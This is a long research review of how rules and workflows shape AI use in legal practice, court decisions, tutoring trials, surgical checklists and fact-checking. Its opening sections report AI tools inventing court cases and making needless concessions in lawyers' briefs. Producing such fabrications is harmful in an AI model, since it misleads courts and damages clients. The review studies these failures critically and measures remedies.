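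- A case that doesn't exist. A free online lookup can catch this.
- A real case that doesn't support the point. Someone has to read it.
- A case that a later court has overturned. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, can flag this.
- An argument that harms the client, such as an unnecessary concession. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

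Software can do the first check without the lawyer's help. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, lets developers check every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million in its collection. The second and fourth checks depend on a person's time and attention, so a protocol could add most there as models invent fewer cases.

#### Do court rules help?

Courts have tried to make lawyers do these checks. UNC Law Library cites a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate with every filing. Lawyers would have declared either that they had used no generative AI or that all AI-written text "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human", as quoted in The Texas Lawbook. A commentary there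 objected that existing rules already covered this and that the certificate could cause side disputes about AI use.

The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings and that using AI would be no excuse. The reminder did not prevent a later case in the same court, in which Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in February 2026 that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief containing quotations and citations that the underlying cases did not support. Vaquill AI reports a penalty of $2,500.

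No study seems to have tested whether verification rules reduce fabricated citations. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford observes that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. That shows the measures are not enough, but there might have been more fabricated citations without them. Where a rule requires lawyers to certify that they checked their citations, a lawyer who skips the check can still sign the certificate.

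Courts adopted their rules at different times, so researchers could compare the change in fake citations in courts that introduced a rule with the change in courts that didn't. But a judge who has just introduced a rule may look up more citations and find more fakes, which would make an effective rule appear to fail. Random audits of filings before and after the rule would avoid this problem.

#### The fall in 2026

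Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19% from the first quarter to the third. By late November he had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter. He told Robert that he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, upgrades reduced the number of cases after years of warnings and penalties had failed to.

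The fall could shrink or disappear, because the database grows as people find and report older decisions. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712. Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the latest total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so more than 200 of them apparently entered the database late. The counts for recent quarters could rise in the same way.

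If the fall is real, it probably understates the improvement per use of AI, because more lawyers now use it. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But "models and tools" combines two layers, the model and the retrieval software around it. Lawyers may also have become more careful after reading about colleagues who were fined. The database can't separate these causes, and Vaquill AI found that it doesn't identify the AI tool in most American cases involving a lawyer.

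The count also covers only hallucinations that a court noticed and discussed. Hicks reports on tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A fall in invented cases would not show whether these errors were also becoming rarer. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that better models have not yet made legal products more reliable, and that the way legal work is organised is a major obstacle.

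### Decision aids for courts

Some of the clearest evidence that AI can reduce legal errors comes from a tool that works through a fixed list of requirements. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which means it wins without a contest. Court staff must first check the claim, and at the Superior Court of Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case to check it against more than a dozen requirements.

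Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, the court should have refused it, for example because the debt was too old. In another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment.

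The researchers then built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, it finds passages in the case files, recommends whether the claim passes and highlights the supporting text in the original document. The reviewer makes the decision. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where reviewers had to search many pages, with up to 62% fewer errors. Court staff have less time than the students had, so the assistant might help them more, or they might accept its mistakes because they are in a hurry.

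Both groups had to judge the same requirements, so the trial measured what AI adds to a checklist but not what the checklist itself contributes. It also did not compare models. Its design does suggest a way to combine AI with a checklist, in which the list specifies what the AI should look for and the highlighted text makes its answer quick to check.

The form of the help can also matter. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students either AI-written summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting in the text. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. According to Worledge and colleagues, the summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

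#### Risk scores before trial

Judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often receive a different kind of decision aid, a risk score. A formula uses facts such as age and past convictions to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. The score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge can override.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these scores when deciding bail, but did not make them follow the scores. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million cases found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

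In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the score in some cases but not in others. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than leaving them to the judge.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reached a different result in a 2023 study of another court system. They compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have done. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so they estimated this from differences between judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance, while the other 10% did better.

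A rule that made overrides harder would probably have improved decisions in that court system and worsened them in Dane County. A court would need to know how accurate its judges and its formula are before choosing such a rule. None of the three studies tested whether a better formula would have helped judges more than a stricter rule about when to follow it.

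## In education, how much depends on the tutor's rules and how much on the model?

In education, the main harm is that pupils don't learn, and their work may not show it, whereas a careful check can reveal a wrong diagnosis or an invented court case. A pupil who copies a chatbot's solutions can hand in perfect homework and learn nothing, which becomes clear only when the pupil has to solve a similar problem alone. Researchers therefore have to test people without AI, as the Minnesota team did with the law students who used Gemini early.

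### One model under two sets of rules

The most direct evidence comes from a high school in Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave pupils the same model under two protocols (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and pupils then worked on practice problems before sitting an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades.

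The researchers varied only the practice period and assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT-4 in a plain chat much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In plain chat, GPT-4 typically gave pupils the solution when they asked. Under the tutoring rules, it first asked to see the pupil's work and then offered one hint at a time. Teachers had also written the correct solution and common mistakes into its instructions. If a pupil said the slope was 2, for example, GPT-4 had to warn that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope.

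| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 with tutoring rules | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Plain chat raised practice scores by 14 points but lowered exam scores by 5, a relative fall of 17%. With the tutoring rules, practice scores rose by 36 points and exam scores stayed within half a point of the textbook group's, so the rules removed more than 90% of the harm from plain chat. They did not clearly raise exam scores above those from ordinary study, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

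The pupils' messages suggest why. In plain chat, they most often just asked for the answer. Under the tutoring rules, they sent more messages per problem, spent 13% more time with the chatbot, and increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers over the four sessions.

Pupils with plain chat didn't notice that they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with the tutoring rules overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A school that relied on practice scores or satisfaction surveys would have concluded that both chatbots worked.

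### Would a better model have prevented the harm?

GPT-4 was poor at mathematics by today's standards. The researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes might have misled pupils, and if so, a model upgrade could have solved the problem.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* comes close to testing this by estimating how each chatbot's effect varied with GPT-4's error rate on a problem. For problems that GPT-4 always solved, plain chat raised practice scores by 36 points, as much as the tutoring rules did on average. But it still lowered scores on the matching exam problems by an estimated 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 points over all problems. By this estimate, a model that never made mistakes would have removed about a third of the harm, while making practice scores look far better.

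These figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for the 3.5-point loss runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2. GPT-4's errors were also not random, since it failed more often on hard problems. Still, Bastani and colleagues found no sign that its reasoning errors carried over to the exam, and concluded that pupils had mostly copied answers without following the solutions.

The tutoring rules both withheld the answer from the pupil and supplied it to the model. Only withholding the answer is a protocol in the strict sense. The advantage of the rules over plain chat was about 6 points on problems that GPT-4 always solved and about 1 point on those where its reasoning always failed. If the supplied solutions had produced the better exam results, the rules should have helped most on problems that GPT-4 usually got wrong. The gap between the two figures could be due to chance,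 but it doesn't support the idea that greater accuracy produced the better results.

The trial can't show whether the harm lasted, because each exam came straight after the practice. It also covered one school, and pupils had only four sessions to learn how to use the chatbot.

### When ordinary chat helps

Open chat does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI, which in practice meant ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although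 chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.068).

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast with Turkey. A practice problem has one answer, which a chatbot can give in a single message, whereas the Middlebury students had to understand a topic, and most of them used the full 35 minutes. They studied for about as long on average with ChatGPT as without it, but it shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching.

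They also used the chatbot differently. From the conversation logs, the researchers judged that 61% of those who used ChatGPT had worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work handed in much better essays than the no-AI group, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without help. Only a handful of students had ChatGPT do the work, and they chose to use it that way, so they may already have differed from the others.

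Experiments that assign how learners work with the AI avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one, in which learners had the same AI tool with or without some rule or guidance. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

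| What the researchers added to the AI tool | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model to withhold answers (Turkey) | +0.18 SD |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Written guidance for learners, in one experiment | +0.22 SD |
| Written guidance for learners, in another | No gain |
| A tutor that gives step-by-step support | No clear difference |

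In the experiment where written guidance failed, learners pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. Changing how people use an AI is evidently not enough unless it makes them think harder about the material. The 0.78 figure is far from the others and should not be taken as typical.

### Trials of structured tutoring

The Turkish tutoring rules only prevented a loss, whereas several other trials have found that structured AI tutoring raised learning. But those trials compared it with lessons or human tutors, not with open chat.

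Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported one of the largest effects in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each of 194 physics students had one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class, in consecutive weeks. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and received feedback instead of listening to a lecture. According to KQED, the AI tutor used the same activities and Kestin's feedback notes for the class, and was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, puts the AI tutor's advantage at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

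Students learned more in less time with the AI, so extra teaching time can't explain the result. The tutor's rules might explain it, but so might working at their own pace or the quality of the notes. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial does not show how much students would have learned from the same model without Kestin's instructions and materials.

In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the AI advises a human tutor who teaches mathematics by text chat. The AI never talks to the pupil. When the tutor clicks a button, the software suggests three replies based on strategies that experienced teachers use, such as asking a guiding question. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for others or ignore them all.

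The trial randomly gave some of 783 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks in 2024. The tutors taught 1,013 American pupils in grades 3 to 6, most of them from poor families. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions with tutors who had access and in 62% of sessions with the others. For the tutors with the lowest ratings, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, which cut failures by about a fifth.

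Tutors used the tool during normal sessions, so extra lessons don't explain the gain, though these tutors also received some training in its use. Since the other tutors had no AI, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the menu of strategies. The messages suggest that teaching changed. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often and were less likely to offer generic praise such as "good try". Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on the end-of-year test, but pupils kept moving between tutors with and without the tool, so a lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

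#### Human tutors who approve the AI's messages

Google and Eedi's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, who used Eedi's online mathematics platform. The platform offers help when a pupil gets a question wrong. Some pupils always received a pre-written hint. The rest chatted with a tutor, and for each chat the software randomly chose whether the tutor worked alone or with LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained further for teaching. In the chats with LearnLM, the model drafted each message and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced it.

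| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row shows how much immediate success can overstate what a pupil has learned. A human tutor beat a hint by 26 points when the pupil retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on a new topic.

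On that new topic, pupils who had chatted with LearnLM were 5.5 points ahead of those who had chatted with a human tutor alone. Plausible effects range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 12.4, so the trial does not establish that LearnLM was better. The evidence that LearnLM was better than a written hint is stronger, but a conversation also gives a pupil more teaching time than a hint does, which could explain some of that difference.

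The trial combined three possible causes, because Google had changed the model through training, the instructions told it to ask questions without revealing the answer, and a human tutor checked every message. Tutors left 74% of the drafts unchanged. When they changed one, the most common reason was pacing, because LearnLM would keep questioning pupils who had understood and wanted to move on. No pupil used LearnLM without a tutor, so the results are little evidence of how it would do alone. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of teaching from its drafts. If they used these in their own chats, LearnLM's measured advantage would be too small.

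### The companies' own learning modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer modes that are supposed to guide students instead of answering right away. OpenAI and Google have published results from randomised trials.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports on more than 300 college students who prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode, and the others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, in relative terms. Neuroscience scores showed no clear difference, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

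Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a longer trial in ordinary classrooms, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers asked teachers in half of the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in all. The other classes kept their regular lessons. Offering Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD (p = 0.029), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

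Teachers used Gemini within existing lessons, so the gain probably did not come from more teaching time. But the trial introduced a chatbot, a set of rules and regular computer use together, and computers alone can make lessons more engaging. Researchers have since registered two further trials of Guided Learning in Indian schools, one in mathematics and one in science. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes both.

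Neither company's trial had a group that used the same chatbot in its ordinary mode. The two trials show that a learning mode can be better than web searches or regular lessons, which is useful for a school that has no AI. Most students already have a chatbot, though, and need to know whether the learning mode is better than what they use now. The Turkish trial made that comparison for GPT-4 and one set of rules, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of study mode, Guided Learning or Anthropic's learning mode.

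### Newer models and better practice

There also seems to be no trial comparing two generations of model under the same tutoring rules. The nearest substitute is *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of many studies. It found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, although GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. Perhaps the lessons rarely required anything the older model couldn't do. But the studies also differed in their tasks, students and tests, which could hide a real advantage of newer models.

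In the British trial, teachers found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 messages, so knowing more school mathematics could hardly have improved the tutoring. Pacing accounted for 44% of their edits and tone for another 20%. A better model might therefore improve the tutoring under the same rules if it could tell when a pupil was bored or had understood.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues varied how practice problems were chosen instead of changing the chatbot. They followed 770 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month programming course. All the pupils used the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a pupil had made a serious effort. Half of them worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the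 difficulty of the next problem based on the pupil's earlier attempts and conversations with the chatbot.

The adaptive order raised scores by 0.15 SD on a written exam taken without AI. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. Pupils with the adaptive order completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time on them and made more attempts, which statistically accounted for nearly the whole gain. They also asked the chatbot better questions and requested the answer less often. The experiment did not randomize study time, so the extra effort may not fully explain the gain.

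The model is unlikely to explain this result, because both groups used the same chatbot. The result also suggests that a protocol can help by choosing suitable problems as well as by restricting the chatbot, since a pupil who gets a problem of the right difficulty may have less reason to ask for the answer.

### Pupils who avoid the rules

In the Turkish trial, a teacher and an assistant made sure nobody opened another website, but a pupil at home can open one at any time. Even within ChatGPT, students can leave study mode by starting a new chat. Furze (2025) points out in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* that nothing stops a frustrated or bored student from switching.

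A trial with chess students shows how strong the temptation to ask for help can be. Bastani's group trained more than 200 of them on a custom app for 12 weeks. Every student received automatic tips at important moments in a game, and half could also ask for help at any time, including for the best move. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students with only the automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could ask for more improved by 30%. The gap was still there weeks after the training ended.

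At first, students rarely asked for the best move. By the end they were asking every three or four moves, even though they said in interviews that asking would not help them win games against people. Strong players did it too, and students who played for enjoyment were only somewhat more restrained. The problem arose because students could always get a good answer with one click. A more capable AI could hardly have prevented this, because chess software already plays far better than any human.

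Professionals also leave optional tools unused. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 points, while the estimated effect of using it in a session was 14 points. The ratio of these effects implies that tutors used it in fewer than 30% of sessions, though they were paid to teach and trained to use it.

Data on how students use the learning modes at home would show how serious the problem is, but the companies do not seem to have published any. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that 69% of pupils in a study in Sierra Leone engaged with Guided Learning, more than the researchers had expected, but those pupils were in class with a teacher who had agreed to use it. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that some students in its trial used study mode much less than others during the 40-minute sessions. The company is now studying nearly 20,000 pupils in Estonia over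 several months, which could provide better evidence.

There are signs that many students use ordinary chatbots to avoid work. FutureEd cites a report by Anthropic that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that are not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study covers what students do when no researcher is watching, though it was not a randomised experiment. The platform's own teaching methods could not stop students from looking for answers elsewhere.

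Pupils can undo much of a protocol's benefit by switching away from it. If half of the pupils given the tutoring rules in the Turkish trial had switched to plain chat, and had then lost as much as the plain-chat group did, the average loss on the exam would have been 2.9 points instead of 0.4. The rules would then have removed less than half of the harm. The actual loss could be larger, because the pupils most eager to copy answers are probably the first to switch.

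Bastani suggests limiting how often students can ask for help, or making them wait 30 seconds for a hint, so that they try the problem first. The chess trial tested neither idea, and a delay might drive more students to another chatbot. Furze wonders whether schools could make study mode compulsory in the software they use to set coursework. That would work for supervised lessons and school accounts, but students doing homework could still use an ordinary chatbot on their phones.

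## When do checklists and structured workflows work, and when do they fail?

Hospitals' successes with checklists and set procedures are one reason people expect protocols to make AI safer. But a gain in a pilot project can disappear in wider use.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud. The team stops three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are facts that one person has and another may need, such as an allergy or how much blood the surgeon expects the patient to lose. Others are steps that someone may have forgotten, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery or counting the sponges.

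In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and New Delhi. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Had a major complication or died | 11.0% | 7.0% |
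| Received all six safety steps that the researchers tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

Deaths fell by almost half and complications by 36%. Complications fell in both the richer countries (from 10.3% to 7.1%) and the poorer ones (from 11.7% to 6.8%).

The Canadian province of Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the change with three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. NEJM Journal Watch reports no difference in deaths after adjusting for patients' risk. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*.

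The Ontario study was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the one in the eight hospitals. If we treat each operation as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in complications runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 0.1. A 36% fall, as in the eight hospitals, would have been 1.4 points. The Ontario researchers used administrative records, which probably missed some complications that the full-time data collectors in the eight hospitals would have found. But if the records missed the same share before and after, a 36% fall would still have shown up.

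#### Why did the gain disappear?

The first result may have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved in the same months would have made the checklist look more effective. Before each hospital introduced the checklist, they also told it about the weaknesses they had found, which could have improved care by itself. The Ontario study had no comparison hospitals either, but a general improvement in surgery would have made the checklist look better there too.

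Later research has not settled the matter. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies, none of them a randomised trial. Another review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, covered 25 studies. In one of these, an American study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, and deaths stayed at about 1%. Only the fall after bowel surgery was statistically significant. When researchers measure this many outcomes, one or two may improve by chance.

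Another possibility is that Ontario's surgical teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported compliance close to 100%, which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health considered unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Staff can tick a form without stopping to talk. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, which is based on observed operations, also found that teams often fell short. However, teams at the eight hospitals still missed at least one of the six steps for 43% of patients. Poor compliance therefore explains the difference only if Ontario's teams changed their habits much less than those teams did.

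A third explanation is that the list worked because of what came with it. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, management support, training, and a visit from the researchers. None had held formal team briefings before, and the list required people to introduce themselves by name and discuss what might go wrong. Haynes and colleagues expected the benefit to come from both the checklist and the "culture changes it signified".

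Their figures give this explanation some support. The share of patients who received all six steps rose by 22.5 points, while the complication rate fell by 4 points. If those additional patients accounted for the whole gain, their complication rate would have had to fall by about 18 points, but the average rate was only 11% to begin with. Some of the gain probably had other causes, such as better communication or patients receiving five steps instead of three.

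I can't choose firmly between these explanations based on the two studies, so a hospital should not expect the checklist alone to halve its deaths.

A trial that gave some hospitals only the list, and others the list with training and a local leader, would test the third explanation. Companies that build AI tools need the answer, because they can put a list into software more easily than they can change how a team works. At Penda Health, the AI's alerts seemed to prevent more errors once colleagues and managers followed up on them.

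I-PASS is a programme for handing patients over between hospital shifts. Its name stands for the five parts of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the plan back. Children's hospitals that adopted it reported fewer medical errors and less preventable harm. But they introduced training, observation and a publicity campaign at the same time, and they too compared results before and after, so the five-part handover may not explain all of the improvement.

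Patient decision aids have stronger evidence, though for a more modest claim. An aid might set out the benefits and risks of surgery and physiotherapy for a painful knee. Many randomised trials have found that such aids help patients understand their options and choose according to what matters to them. The trials provide much less evidence about whether patients end up healthier.

### Answering before the AI does

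Several research teams have tried to build a similar pause into work with AI. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", making people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer-first rule reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but also lowered people's trust in the AI. People disliked the extra effort. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that the benefit was greatest among those who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need the rule may benefit least from it.

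Spillner and colleagues then tested the answer-first rule themselves and got the opposite result. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each person read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half answered first, saw the prediction and then answered again. The AI was simulated and was wrong about four of the 15 students.

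The abstract reports no evidence that the rule reduced overreliance, but the results show that people who answered first were significantly more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong (p = 0.001), with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, if 50% of people agreed with a wrong prediction they saw immediately, about 61% would agree with it after answering first. People who answered first also took longer to complete the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

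Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's view. The measure may also exaggerate the AI's influence, because it counts every final answer that matches a wrong prediction, including those people reached by themselves. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, and the participants had nothing at stake.

A face-matching experiment shows how the rule can reduce one kind of error and increase another. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one part, people saw its answer along with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw its answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

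| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown immediately | Person answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person wrong, AI also wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. People did better with the answer-first rule when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, the opposite of the rule's purpose. Much of the problem came from cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake. The software showed no advice in those cases, so nothing prompted the person to look again.

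When the AI did disagree, people changed their answer only 44% of the time, although the AI was usually right. Similarly, in the knee-scan study, radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis gained less from the AI. Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often after answering first. The rule therefore seems to make some people more stubborn and others more open to advice, so a company can't rely on it to catch the AI's mistakes.

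Letting people decide when to see the advice did not help either. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people asked for it in about 27% of cases and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it. They tended to follow the advice they asked for, whether it was right or wrong.

### A compulsory way of working together

The Gap Inc. experiment in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* tested a more demanding protocol. It gave 194 pairs of employees 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could work however they liked, while the rest had to meet on Microsoft Teams, discuss the plan aloud, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

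| | Free to choose | Compulsory protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length | 740 words | 454 words |

The protocol group did worse on every part of the marking scheme. However, the comparison has several flaws:

- **Time of day.** Everyone who was free to choose worked in the morning, and everyone with the protocol worked in the afternoon. Tiredness alone would need to have an unusually large effect to explain the gap, but the afternoon session could have differed in other ways, such as a slower network.
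- **Failed connections.** Of the 165 people in the protocol group whose answers the researchers could classify, 77 said they had been unable to meet their partner online. Only 37 had met and used Copilot together as intended.
- **Missing documents.** The pairs that failed to finish might have differed from the rest. Under the most favourable assumption about them, the protocol group would still have scored 3.3 points lower.
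- **Marking.** The AI that graded the documents tended to give longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

The failed connections don't fully explain the protocol's poor result, because even the pairs that followed it averaged only 12.5 points, compared with 17.2 for pairs that were free to choose. But these groups were no longer random, and the pairs that managed to meet may have lost time getting connected. The trial is good evidence that this protocol failed that afternoon, but weaker evidence of how it would do with reliable technology and some practice.

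#### Did a change of attitude work better?

Later in each session, employees worked alone on a reply to concerns about AI. Before they started, a short training session encouraged those who had used the protocol to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned about Copilot's features. The protocol group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.22).

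So many people got full marks that the average had little room to rise. The researchers therefore also compared the share of documents with a perfect score, which was 77.0% after the thought-partner training and 61.8% after the standard training (p = 0.022). They chose this measure after seeing the scores.

It also leaves out everyone who did not submit a document. Only 87 of the 194 people assigned to the thought-partner training submitted one, compared with 123 of the 194 assigned to the standard training. Counting everyone assigned, 67 people (35%) produced a perfect document after the thought-partner training and 76 (39%) after the standard training. The apparent advantage may therefore be due to differences in who finished. This part of the experiment does not establish that a change of attitude works better than a protocol.

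### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A protocol can also reduce the work people do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a handoff rule for fact-checking. They paid members of the public to judge correctly whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

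If an AI is well calibrated, its confidence ratings can be used to choose which decisions to leave to it. When it rates a statement 50% likely to be true, its answer is right half the time, but people who saw that rating were right about 62% of the time. When it rates a statement 81% likely to be true, its answer is right 81% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would be right only 79% of the time because they sometimes overruled it. From a first experiment, the researchers calculated that the AI should decide when its rating was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the rest.

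A second experiment compared this rule with the alternatives:

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's rating | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | none |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its rating | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its rating | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

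The best rule scored 2.6 points higher than showing people the AI's rating every time, and it more than halved their work. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the rating in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

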